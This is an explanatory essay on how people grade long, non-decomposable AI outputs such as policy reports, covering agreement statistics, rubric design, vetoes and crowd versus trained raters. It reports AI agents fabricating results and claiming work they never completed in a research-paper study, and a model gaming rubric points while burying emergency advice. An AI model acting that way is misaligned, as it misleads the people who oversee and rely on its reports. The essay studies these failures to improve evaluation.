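# Grading long, open-ended AI outputs that cannot be split into parts or settled by vote

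## Why some long outputs cannot be graded in parts or by vote

In human evaluation of AI systems, people read what a model has produced and record how good it is. This is well established for short outputs. A person marks an image label or a translated sentence right or wrong, and if the mark seems doubtful, the organiser pays a few more people to mark it too. But models now also write research papers, policy reports and long arguments, and the methods used for short outputs mostly do not work for these, because much of their quality depends on how their parts fit together.

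Suppose a city asks a model whether it should replace its water mains and gets back a 6,000-word report. The report estimates how often the old pipes will break and what replacing them would cost, compares replacement with repairing pipes as they fail, goes through the ways to pay, and ends with a recommendation. An engineer can check the break rates and an accountant can check the sums, but someone has to read the whole report to judge whether the council should act on the recommendation.

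### What human grades are for

The most direct use of a grade is in training. If people can tell good reports from bad ones, a developer can reward the model for the good ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, makes this point in an essay on automating alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend). He adds that evaluation helps even without direct training, since a developer who can recognise good work can keep adjusting a system until it produces some. Bad grades do damage through the same training and adjustments. A model may cheat its way to a high mark (reward hacking) or win approval by telling graders what they want to hear (sycophancy). Graders may also have no idea what to think of the output, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness.

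Grades also measure what models can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work from 44 occupations, had experts in each occupation rank unlabelled work, some by models and some by people. It used these comparisons as its main measure because the work was too complex to grade automatically with confidence.

Automated judges, which are models that grade other models' work, are themselves checked against human grades. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice to validate such judges by comparing their verdicts with human preferences. *DEER* (2025) is a typical case: two specialists independently rated each of 45 reports in their own field, and the researchers then measured how closely five language models' ratings followed the specialists'. Cheap automated grading therefore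 still requires human grades, because somebody needs them to decide whether to trust the judge.

### Splitting the work

The usual ways to control quality come from crowdsourcing, in which a requester gives work to people through an open online platform. Amazon launched the best-known platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. It supported only short, easy jobs, which researchers call microtasks. A requester with a large job splits it into microtasks, gives each one to several people, and keeps the answer that most of them chose.

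If workers err independently and each picks the right one of two labels 70% of the time, a majority vote of three workers is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time.

Splitting work into parts has some experimental support. Khan, Papangelis and colleagues (2019), in *Macrotask Crowdsourcing*, describe a 2015 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people added ten numbers, sorted seven lines of text or transcribed thirty seconds of audio, either in one go or in small steps. The small steps could take longer in total, but the results were better and the work was easier. The choice of tasks matters, though. Splitting a sum loses nothing, because the total is right if every partial sum is right. Khan and colleagues doubt that similar gains would appear for tasks like designing a logo, and a policy report is even less like the tasks in the experiment.

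Suppose an organiser cuts the water-mains report into sections and sends each one to a different grader. The risk section carefully shows that nearly all breaks occur in cast-iron pipe from before 1940, which makes up a fifth of the network. The cost section gives a competent estimate for replacing the whole network. The financing section is sound and starts from that estimate. Every grader gives eight out of ten, so the average is eight, but the report is bad because it recommends replacing all the pipes when its evidence supports replacing only a fifth of them. No grader saw both the evidence and the recommendation. Graders can also undervalue useful material this way. A long passage on soil acidity may look like padding to someone who reads only that section, even though it explains the breaks.

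Work like this is non-decomposable. The term comes from research on macrotasks, the longer and more skilled jobs that crowdsourcing researchers contrast with microtasks. Schmitz and Lykourentzou (2018), in *Online sequencing of non-decomposable macrotasks in expert crowdsourcing*, define non-decomposition as a property of certain complex problems that "divide-and-conquer" methods cannot handle, such as defining a research methodology. Their preprint on the same problem, Schmitz and Lykourentzou (2016), *It's about time*, has a plainer example: nobody can write a document by breaking the job down to single sentences. (Their alternative is to have experts improve the work one after another.)

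Khan and colleagues give two reasons why splitting such work produces meaningless results. The areas of knowledge it draws on depend on one another, and whoever does the work has to keep the whole context in mind. Both reasons apply to the water mains. The condition of the pipes determines which ones to price, and the price determines how much the city must borrow. A reader who has lost track of the pipes' condition cannot judge the borrowing.

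The length of a job is a poor guide to whether it can be split. Captioning 6,000 photographs takes a long time but splits easily. In the opening chapter of *Macrotask Crowdsourcing*, Lykourentzou, Khan and colleagues (2019) complain that the term "macrotask" is used inconsistently, and some writers apply it to any job that takes a long time. Whether work on a document can be split also depends on what the requester wants done. The chapter counts editing and correcting a document among the jobs that can be split once an expert has designed the workflow, so a crowd could proofread the water-mains report in pieces, but it could not judge the report that way.

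This definition mostly concerns how people produce work. For grading, we can adapt it slightly and call work non-decomposable if its quality depends on how its parts fit together, so that grades of the parts do not add up to a grade of the whole. Work produced in separate parts may still need to be graded as a whole. For example, six consultants could each write one section of a report on water mains without speaking to one another, and the council would still have to judge the report as one argument.

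### Merging reports and combining grades

Long, open-ended outputs also violate the assumptions behind voting. According to *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing*, a survey by Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024), standard methods for pooling answers assume that the candidate answers are independent and come from a finite set, and that an exact measure of quality exists, so each task has one true answer. If five models write about the water mains, they produce five different texts, so no text gets a second vote, and several of the texts may be good.

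An organiser could convert each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then find the report closest to the others. Chai and colleagues point out that different conversion methods pick up different aspects of a text, so they disagree about which texts are close. Even a perfect method would only find the most typical report, which may not be the best.

If three reports favour replacing the pipes and two favour waiting, a vote on the conclusion settles the yes-or-no question but discards the reasoning. Of the three reports in favour, one may rest on rising break rates and another on a health risk from lead that the first explicitly dismisses. Counting them as two votes for the same position overstates their agreement. Combining the best sections of different reports works no better. If the cost section of one report assumes that new pipes last 50 years and the financing section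 of another spreads the payments over 80, the combined report has the city paying for the pipes for 30 years after they are due to be replaced.

People often confuse merging reports in this way with combining several grades of one report, perhaps because both are called aggregation. To combine grades, an organiser has several people each read the same whole report, then pools their verdicts. This remains possible for non-decomposable work. The reports all differ, but the verdicts come from a short list, such as accept or reject, so counting them makes sense. Schmitz and Lykourentzou draw roughly the same division, with majority votes for microtasks and outside judgement, such as peer review, for macrotasks. However, voting assumes that graders err independently. If the same fluent summary misleads all five readers of a report, their five votes are worth little more than one.

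In practice, reading time limits how many expert opinions organisers can collect. Hwang and colleagues paid five experts about $31 an hour to read and rank three reports on a question, and each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. For 200 questions with two experts on each, that comes to at least 300 hours and more than $9,000 in wages. The comparisons in *GDPval* took over an hour each on average, and the researchers collected nine for every task and model across 220 tasks. A sixth opinion on an image label takes a few seconds, while one on the water-mains report requires a full reading by someone who understands pipes or public finance. Organisers therefore tend to stop early, with two experts per report in *DEER* and three per piece of work in *GDPval*.

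### Agreement, reliability and validity

Because each report gets so few verdicts, the reliability and validity of each one matter a good deal. Reliability is how far a grade would stay the same if other graders, or the same grader later, judged the same output. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to clinical questions, measured how often experts agreed with one another and, on repeated items, how often an expert agreed with their own earlier rating. Validity is how far a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Two graders who both reward confident prose may agree on every water-mains report and still be wrong about many of them.

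The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders read the same 100 reports and accept or reject each one.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First grader rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 reports, so percent agreement is 75%. But the first grader accepts 75% of reports and the second accepts 70%, and two people with those habits would often agree without reading a word. By chance they would both accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the reports and both reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60% agreement from chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

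κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two graders have a kappa of 0.375, which is much less impressive than their raw agreement rate of 75%.

Correcting for chance agreement often makes a large difference. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers report their use of human annotators, two people gave the same label 79.2% of the time, but the corrected figure was 0.585, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. For rare labels, the corrected figure can fall below zero, which means people agreed less often than chance would predict.

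Kappa also has a drawback, because it can be low even when graders usually agree, if nearly every report passes. Graders then have few chances to show that they can tell good reports from bad ones. If the graders in the table had both accepted 70 reports and both rejected only 5, with the disagreements unchanged, percent agreement would still be 75%, but chance agreement would rise to 71% and kappa would drop to 0.14.

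Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *GeopoliticalQA*, where three analysts scored 100 question-and-answer pairs about intelligence reports on a scale of 1 to 3. At least two analysts agreed on 99% of the scores, yet the mean kappa was 0.24. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the many top scores and to one stricter analyst, and they conclude that the analysts agreed well about which items were sound. That may be right, but the 99% is weak support for it, because three people choosing among the three scores at random would still produce a majority 78% of the time. All three analysts gave the same score in 63% of cases, which is more informative. These items were also short and took far less reading than a report would.

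Researchers find modest agreement among people who grade whole reports. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports. That figure counts a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other named a winner. With half credit for such cases, it rises to 82.9%. Several of the systems that wrote the reports were also close in quality, which makes agreement harder. By contrast, annotators in *DRBench Pro* (2026) who checked long reports against single items of a rubric (a written list of criteria) reached a kappa of 0.841.

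Some disagreement about whole reports comes from experts valuing different qualities, not from carelessness. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings with their ratings on separate criteria. One expert's preferences mainly matched how relevant and complete a report was, while another put much more weight on whether the cited sources supported the claims. Pooling more grades would reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but it would not determine which expert has the better standard for a good report.

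Disagreement among experts makes human grades a weaker yardstick for automated judges. The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as the experts matched one another. That could be read as a success for the judge, but equally, when experts disagree this much, a mismatch between judge and expert does not show which one erred. The gap was similar in *GDPval*, where the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider their grader a full substitute for people. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing pairs of AI-written research reports agreed with the judge more often (68%) than with one another (58%). However, there were only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to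 80%, so the difference may be due to chance.

### When evaluation consists of thinking about it

Validity is harder to establish than reliability, because checking it takes some independent access to the right answer. Carlsmith sorts fields of research by how much of that access people have. In some fields, people can measure progress with a single number, such as a model's error when it predicts text. Ordinary empirical science has fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good or how to read its result, but researchers can keep correcting their answers with new experiments. Mathematicians can use proofs in a similar way. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that has neither check, including philosophy, futurism, some political debate and part of alignment research, such as criticising approaches that nobody can test yet or working out an overall strategy. People evaluate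 such work by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right.

Carlsmith considers the human record at this "pretty weak", mainly citing how widespread and stubborn the disagreements are. Persistent disagreement among experts suggests low reliability, and with no answer to compare against, nobody can measure validity directly. But he thinks that human reflection provides some signal and that philosophy has made progress. He leaves open whether conceptual work will prove harder to automate than experimental work in practice. He also regards a large part of alignment research as ordinary empirical science and is fairly optimistic about it.

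He doubts that splitting up the evaluation would help. A giant team of average Mechanical Turk workers, he writes, seems badly placed to judge a new piece of string theory, even if the job were broken into many sub-tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. He also expects it will often be hard to evaluate a paper by evaluating its paragraphs. He presents both views as expectations. The one experiment he mentions alongside them, run by the research organisation Ought in 2020, was about programming, and splitting up the tasks was less efficient than letting one person do them.

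Carlsmith also observes that people judging a colleague's research usually know something about the colleague, above all that he or she was honestly trying to get it right. Similarly, a city that hires an engineering firm can ask how the firm's last three forecasts turned out. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so graders have to rely more on the text itself.

The water-mains report falls partly into each of his categories. Next winter's bursts will test the predicted break rates. The recommendation is harder to test. If the city replaces the pipes, nobody will learn how many of the old ones would have failed, and if it waits, the consequences may take decades to appear. A developer who wants to use a grade of that recommendation for training this year can rely only on careful readers' judgment of the argument.

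## Checking which parts of an output can still be graded separately

Graders can check much of the water-mains report without judging its argument. For example, they can check whether the studies it cites exist. Doing these checks first saves time for the few people who can judge all 6,000 words, and shows the organiser which questions still need their judgment.

An organiser goes through the council's brief and the report and lists everything that someone might check. An item can go to a separate grader if a competent person could settle it with only the passage and the records or sources behind it, and if rewriting the rest of the report wouldn't change the answer. For example, if the report gives a rate of 24 breaks a year per 100 km of pipe, a clerk with the city's repair log can confirm or correct that figure, whatever the financing section contains. The claim that full replacement is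 the cheapest option meets neither condition, because it depends on which pipes are failing, how long new ones last and what repairs would cost in the meantime.

| Check | Who can do it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources exist and support the sentences that cite them | A crowd grader, or a domain expert if the source is technical | Whether the report ignores contrary sources |
| Figures match the records and the sums are right | An engineer or accountant | Whether the decision depends on these figures |
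| The report contains what the brief requires | A crowd grader with a copy of the brief | Whether it considers the serious alternatives |
| All sections assume the same pipe length, lifetime and interest rate | One person comparing the sections | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |

A grader can compare the assumptions in different passages without judging the whole output. For example, a person with a list of those assumptions would catch an 80-year loan on pipes that last 50 years.

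Grading the separable parts usually leaves open whether the conclusion follows, what the report omits, whether it offers anything original and whether it is coherent. Omissions are hard to grade because a grader can only check for the ones somebody foresaw. The rubric in *DEER* has 66 items on whether a report includes what it should and 35 on the quality of what it includes. A rubric like that will reveal a missing discussion of lead pipes only if its writer thought of lead. Originality depends on what other people have written, so a grader can't judge it from the report alone.

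The remainder is worth trying to split once more. In the earlier example, a report recommended replacing all the pipes when its evidence supported replacing only a fifth of them. A grader can answer "Does the recommendation cover the same pipes as the evidence?" from two passages, but somebody had to read both sections and notice the problem before anyone could write the question. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logical quality in research reports, uses a model to draft questions of this kind for each report, with pointers to the passages worth inspecting. Trained annotators reject badly formed questions before using the rest.

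### Grading sentences and grading whole answers

In *LONGQAEVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested which qualities of an answer benefit from being graded in small pieces. They hired six physicians through a freelance platform and gave them detailed written definitions and examples. The physicians graded answers to 100 questions from real patients, with each question answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three of the six graded each answer for correctness, relevance and safety (whether it explained the risks). They graded it once as a whole and once by grading up to six randomly chosen sentences, highlighted within the full answer.

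The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, a relative of Cohen's, and scored the sentence grades in two ways.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Safety | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Finer-grained grading made physicians agree more about correctness but much less about relevance. For safety, the gain depended on the scoring method, and Bologna and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They suggest that graders can check a factual sentence against medical knowledge, whereas relevance depends on several sentences together. Missing context doesn't explain the lower agreement on relevance, because the physicians could see the full answer both times.

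Agreement on correctness may be high partly because the physicians judged nearly every sentence correct. Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for this, because it is calculated as if graders who guess would use all the categories equally often.

The physicians' own answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence, while GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers mistook length for accuracy. That's plausible, but a short answer can also mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. The lower mark would then reflect a real fault that sentence grading can't find. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

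Grading six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading the whole answer. Grading only three took about as long as grading the whole answer, and the ratings correlated above 0.8 with those from six. Sampling works well for estimating an error rate. If the water-mains report has 300 sentences and a grader checks a random 60, the share of wrong sentences in the sample will probably be close to the share in the whole report. But the grader has an 80% chance of missing any particular sentence, including the one the recommendation depends on.

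### What rubrics do well

An organiser can collect the separate checks in a rubric. Rubrics are cheap to apply, because people with little training can check many of the items and a model can check more. The close agreement on single items in *DRBench Pro* suggests that rubrics are also repeatable. They explain the grade too. A developer who sees that the report failed the item on interest rates knows what to fix, but couldn't learn that from a score of six out of ten.

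*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) makes a strong case for rubrics. Model judges with a rubric reached an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 to 0.98, against 0.466 on questions without one. The paper warns against taking that contrast at face value, and such correlations, like kappa, fall when the answers receive similar scores. A fairer test kept the same questions but reduced the rubric to the official answer. Agreement was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the right answer, and open-ended questions, such as whether to replace the water mains, have no official answer.

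Good rubrics are also hard to get. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, calls expert-written rubrics the bottleneck, because machine-written rubrics did worse when researchers compared the two. It adds that weighing, judgement and persuasiveness may be hard to grade with criteria fixed in advance.

Graders can also agree closely on a total score but poorly on some of the items in it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), readers using a Korean writing rubric had an intraclass correlation of 0.821 for the total score but only 0.405 for creativity and 0.231 for natural phrasing. Two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of the gap between the models' essays and the students'.

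Rubric scores predict people's overall preferences moderately well. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) fitted a weighted combination of nine scores, most of them from automatic tools, to human choices between pairs of long answers. The combination picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) received the largest positive weights, and factuality received 0.05. Most of the choices came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may not have checked any facts, so the low weight on factuality is weak evidence that facts are unimportant. It does suggest that an organiser who collects only overall preferences will learn little about accuracy.

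### How a total hides the failure that matters

The usual way to turn a rubric into a grade is a weighted sum:

score = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

*ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding up rubric scores assumes each criterion contributes to quality independently and linearly. The water-mains report violates this assumption. Suppose its rubric has 20 equally weighted items, one of which requires the report to recommend replacing only pipes that the evidence shows are failing. Report A fails that item and passes the rest, so it scores 95%. Report B makes the right recommendation but lacks a map, a glossary and a current interest rate, so it scores 85%. A council that relied on the totals would choose Report A and dig up four-fifths of its network unnecessarily.

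In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure this problem with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an output can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion. For the rubric above, it is 95%.

Training a model on such totals makes the problem worse, because the model learns to collect the points that are easiest to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model that was rewarded for the weighted sum of medical criteria its answers met. Its score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency case, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters of other text.

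The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the reward paid for. Naming an extra item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the crucial advice cost 0.9. Models rather than clinicians did all the scoring, including the scoring on the physicians' criteria. But two model judges with no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. (In creative and other writing they preferred the trained one, so the damage depends on the domain.)

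Giving the decisive item more weight can make Report A fail, but it also lets a report pass while missing most of the other items. To push Report A below a pass mark of 60%, the decisive item needs 13 times the weight of each of the others, which leaves Report A with 19/32, or 59%. A report with the right recommendation then passes after meeting only seven of the other nineteen items (20/32, or 63%). People also set weights badly. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing five expert roles decided which criteria were essential, so some of those ten may reflect the model's mistakes.

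Another repair turns criteria into necessary conditions, which an output must meet whatever else it does well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss without changing their wording. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Neither method catches faults that no criterion covers, such as burying the advice, so the researchers added a clause to each group that cancels its credit for failures like delaying urgent care. With both groups and clauses, the score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8, still well short of the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so success in one can offset failure in another.

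A veto closes that gap. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the total by 0 if the output breaks any hard constraint and by 1 otherwise. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) does much the same with "gate" items, so a response that recommends lilies, which poison cats, to a cat owner scores zero even if its other details are sound. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a program that would crash the tool scores zero even if it would cut nearly the right shape. A grading scheme can easily lack the veto its designers intended. The instructions for rubric writers in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential item as one whose omission "invalidates the response", but a weighted sum only deducts points for the omission.

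With vetoes, a single grading error can fail a good report. If a grader judges each of 20 necessary conditions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a report that meets all of them has a 36% chance of passing. With five conditions, the chance is 77%. This is a good reason to keep vetoes for the few conditions that decide whether a report is acceptable. Vetoes, like weights, also apply only to faults that someone has listed.

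Two findings suggest that the method of adding up scores matters less than all this implies. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied the weights and grouping, and found no consistent improvement. The design of the criteria mattered more. In *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026), crediting items one by one instead of in all-or-nothing groups raised one system's score by 3.14 points but left the order of eight systems unchanged. However, both results cover many outputs, and a ranking of systems can stay the same despite errors that would mislead a council reading a single report.

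### Scientists' necessary conditions for a research paper

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, applied necessary conditions to whole research papers. They recruited 10 scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and stated what each follow-up would have to achieve. A model expanded these statements into task descriptions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. One draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the highest standard was improvement on four of the five, using at most half the measurements.

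Nine AI agents (models that work through a long task with tools) then attempted each follow-up. They had the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, with no time limit. Each had to submit a paper, its code and its experiment logs. A submission counted as valid only if it passed every item under three headings: integrity (no fabricated or untraceable results), completeness (all required files and records) and sufficiency (meeting the scientist's standard for success).

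None of the 135 submissions was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, and the 21 that passed came from three models: GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never completed. Someone reading only the paper could hardly have found most of these faults, which is a strong argument for checking the code and logs separately. Only one submission was complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

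The same results look much better as averages. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the integrity items and 83.6% of the items specific to the research direction, yet produced no valid paper. The strict verdict is distorted too, because some of its conditions are clerical. More submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan (128), than missed the scientific targets (83), so the zero doesn't mean every paper failed as science. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule to 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's standard on 4 of its 15 papers.

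GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own submissions along with the rest. Lee and colleagues had it grade each submission four times and took the majority verdict on every item. In a separate test on 52 submissions, it gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single items but repeated its overall grade for only 57.7% of submissions, since one changed item can reverse a strict overall grade.

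### What the scientists criticised

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compared the rubrics with scientists' judgements. The scientists who wrote the original papers each received three AI-written follow-ups, anonymised and in random order. They said whether each follow-up met its goal, which major weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and how its quality and impact compared with their own paper. The researchers split these answers into single criticisms and looked for a rubric item that addressed each one. When they found such an item, they compared the judge's verdict with the scientist's.

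| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | With a matching rubric item | Judge agreed, where an item existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The automated grading therefore both addressed and confirmed about 35 of the 73 criticisms on quality and impact, less than half. The uncertainty ranges are wide (52% to 100% for the 75% figure), but the decline from the top row to the bottom fits the rubrics' purpose. The perfect score in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because no submission met all the conditions and the study couldn't test whether the rubrics would recognise a success. The study also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it didn't count faults that the judge found and the scientists would have dismissed.

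Some of the missed criticisms had no matching item. One scientist complained that a paper told no story and didn't guide the reader through its findings. Other missed criticisms had a matching item that didn't catch the fault. A follow-up on modelling the forces between atoms compared its method with several earlier ones, and the judge passed both items on the use of prior work. The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there but objected that they only summarised the earlier methods and didn't explain why the new one took the form it did.

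Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics reliably check the necessary conditions, while judgements of scientific merit still need experts. Meeting the necessary conditions does not show that a work is good. Even meeting the items under "sufficiency" only shows that a paper clears the minimum its scientist wrote down. Lee and colleagues propose adding items to cover the criticisms that scientists make after reading, but the next paper may fail in a way that nobody has listed.

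The water-mains report could also earn a point for a comparison that doesn't support its recommendation. If the council's rubric requires a comparison with other cities, a page on three of them earns the point. But all three may have replaced only their oldest pipes, and the report may describe this accurately before recommending that the city replace all of its pipes. A grader who checks only the comparison will find nothing wrong.

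## How crowd graders differ from trained oversight raters

After the separate checks, someone still has to read the whole water-mains report, and the organiser has to decide whom to hire. Much of the research on human grading used crowd graders, who sign up through an open platform, usually earn a fixed sum per item, get little training and have no lasting tie to the project. A developer that wants grades for training a model or checking its safety can instead employ trained oversight raters, whom it selects, teaches and monitors. Findings about crowd graders may not hold for trained raters, and people in either group may know nothing about water mains.

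### How the two groups work

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, hired 420 crowd judges to compare answers of about 250 words, which people and a language model had written from search results. They called the resulting collection CrowdRAG-25. By contrast, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, employed labellers for OpenAI to compare short summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a model on their choices.

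| | Crowd judges (Gienapp and colleagues) | Trained labellers (Stiennon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The platform Prolific, with filters for language, country and past approval | A freelance platform and two labelling companies, then a paid trial |
| Pay | $5.50 per questionnaire of 15 pairs | Hourly wage |
| Time | 25 minutes on average, at least 10 | A minimum speed to pass the trial |
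| Instructions and feedback | Instructions before the start | Detailed criteria with examples, then regular feedback, a chat room and office hours |
| Length of service | About 16 pairs per person | The whole project, for good labellers |
| Subject knowledge | No special knowledge | No special knowledge, since the posts suited general readers |
| Accountability | Rejection of hurried work | Regular checks against colleagues and researchers, and dismissal of the weakest |

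Piece rates reward people for hurrying. A judge who spent the average 25 minutes on a questionnaire earned $13.20 an hour, but one who finished just above the 10-minute minimum earned almost $33. An hourly wage removes the incentive to work quickly, which may be why Stiennon and colleagues required a minimum speed.

An organiser can't infer much from the platform about which kind of grader they are getting. The freelance marketplace Upwork supplied some of Stiennon's labellers and also the certified English teachers who rated stories for *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023). The teachers were also paid a piece rate, $140 per 200 stories, but it was high enough that they could average 90 seconds a story and still make $28 an hour.

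Some projects fall between the two arrangements. *TuringAdvice* (2020) used Mechanical Turk workers to judge which of two pieces of advice was more helpful, but gave them a qualification exam and feedback, and paid them at least $15 an hour. At the trained end, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) often had a second labeller write detailed comments on the first one's work, and the first could reply.

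Readers often can't tell how a study qualified or paid its graders. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk workers to grade machine-written text. Of these, 32 did not report the qualifications required, and 35 did not report the pay.

Crowd graders might do worse than trained raters because they put in too little effort, lack skill at applying a standard, lack knowledge of the subject, or have a different idea of what good work is. These causes have different remedies, so it's worth separating them as far as the evidence allows.

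### Effort

Karpinska and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which Mechanical Turk workers rated 200 stories of up to 150 words for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a prompt. Three workers rated each story, and each earned $0.20 per story. The platform's timings were unreliable because workers opened several tasks at once, so the researchers measured the gaps between submissions. One worker had a median time of 13 seconds per story. At that speed a worker would earn $55 an hour, compared with $8 an hour at 90 seconds per story.

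On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. The researchers had tried to exclude careless workers by requiring 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%. But people who post tasks rarely reject work, and by one estimate 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%, so the approval requirement excludes hardly anyone.

When different workers repeated the task on each of three days, rating human-written stories, Krippendorff's alphas for coherence were only 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13. On the worst day, excluding workers who rushed raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33 out of 5, so low effort probably distorted the scores as well as adding noise.

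Effort doesn't fully explain the results of these experiments. Workers gave similar scores to human stories and to stories by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, when each worker saw only one kind. When they saw both kinds side by side for the same prompt, they scored the human story clearly higher. Evidently they could notice the difference but had no steady standard for judging a story by itself.

English teachers did distinguish human-written stories from GPT-2's, but they took longer to grade the GPT-2 stories and agreed less about them. Models now write far better than GPT-2, so this result is weak evidence that teachers could distinguish machine-written stories from human ones today.

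### Skill and instructions

Even a diligent grader has to know what to look for. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained evaluators mostly focused on surface features such as fluency. It recommended training them with examples or employing qualified evaluators over a longer period. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, reports evidence that crowd workers struggle to judge whether a text is useful or repeats itself, though they can judge some other qualities.

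How much skill matters depends on the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had several groups label single sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to identify which aspect a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. The harder task also required marking the exact phrase that named the aspect. The table gives agreement within each group, on a scale where 100 means identical labels.

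| Group | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79 | 32 |
| Students | 63 | 51 |
| Two experienced annotators | 87 | 72 |
| One language model, run five times | 97 | 90 |

The experienced annotators labelled a different set of sentences and discussed their disagreements after each batch, so skill explains only part of their lead. The students' low score on the easier task is also misleading, because two of them misread the guideline and labelled every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". The researchers then warned the crowd workers about this mistake, and the crowd workers agreed better on that task.

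Donhauser and colleagues also trained models on each group's labels. On the easier task, a Llama model trained on crowd labels scored 85.6, close to the 86.4 scored by one trained on an expert's labels. The gap was wider on the harder task, where the scores were 65.5 and 71.5. Judging an argument is harder than either task, which suggests that a crowd would do even worse at it, but the experiment didn't test this.

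Better instructions can reduce the disagreement among the same graders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text was about taxes. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled the texts, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. For one task, the authors rewrote vague instructions to define the category and explain how to label mixed cases, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

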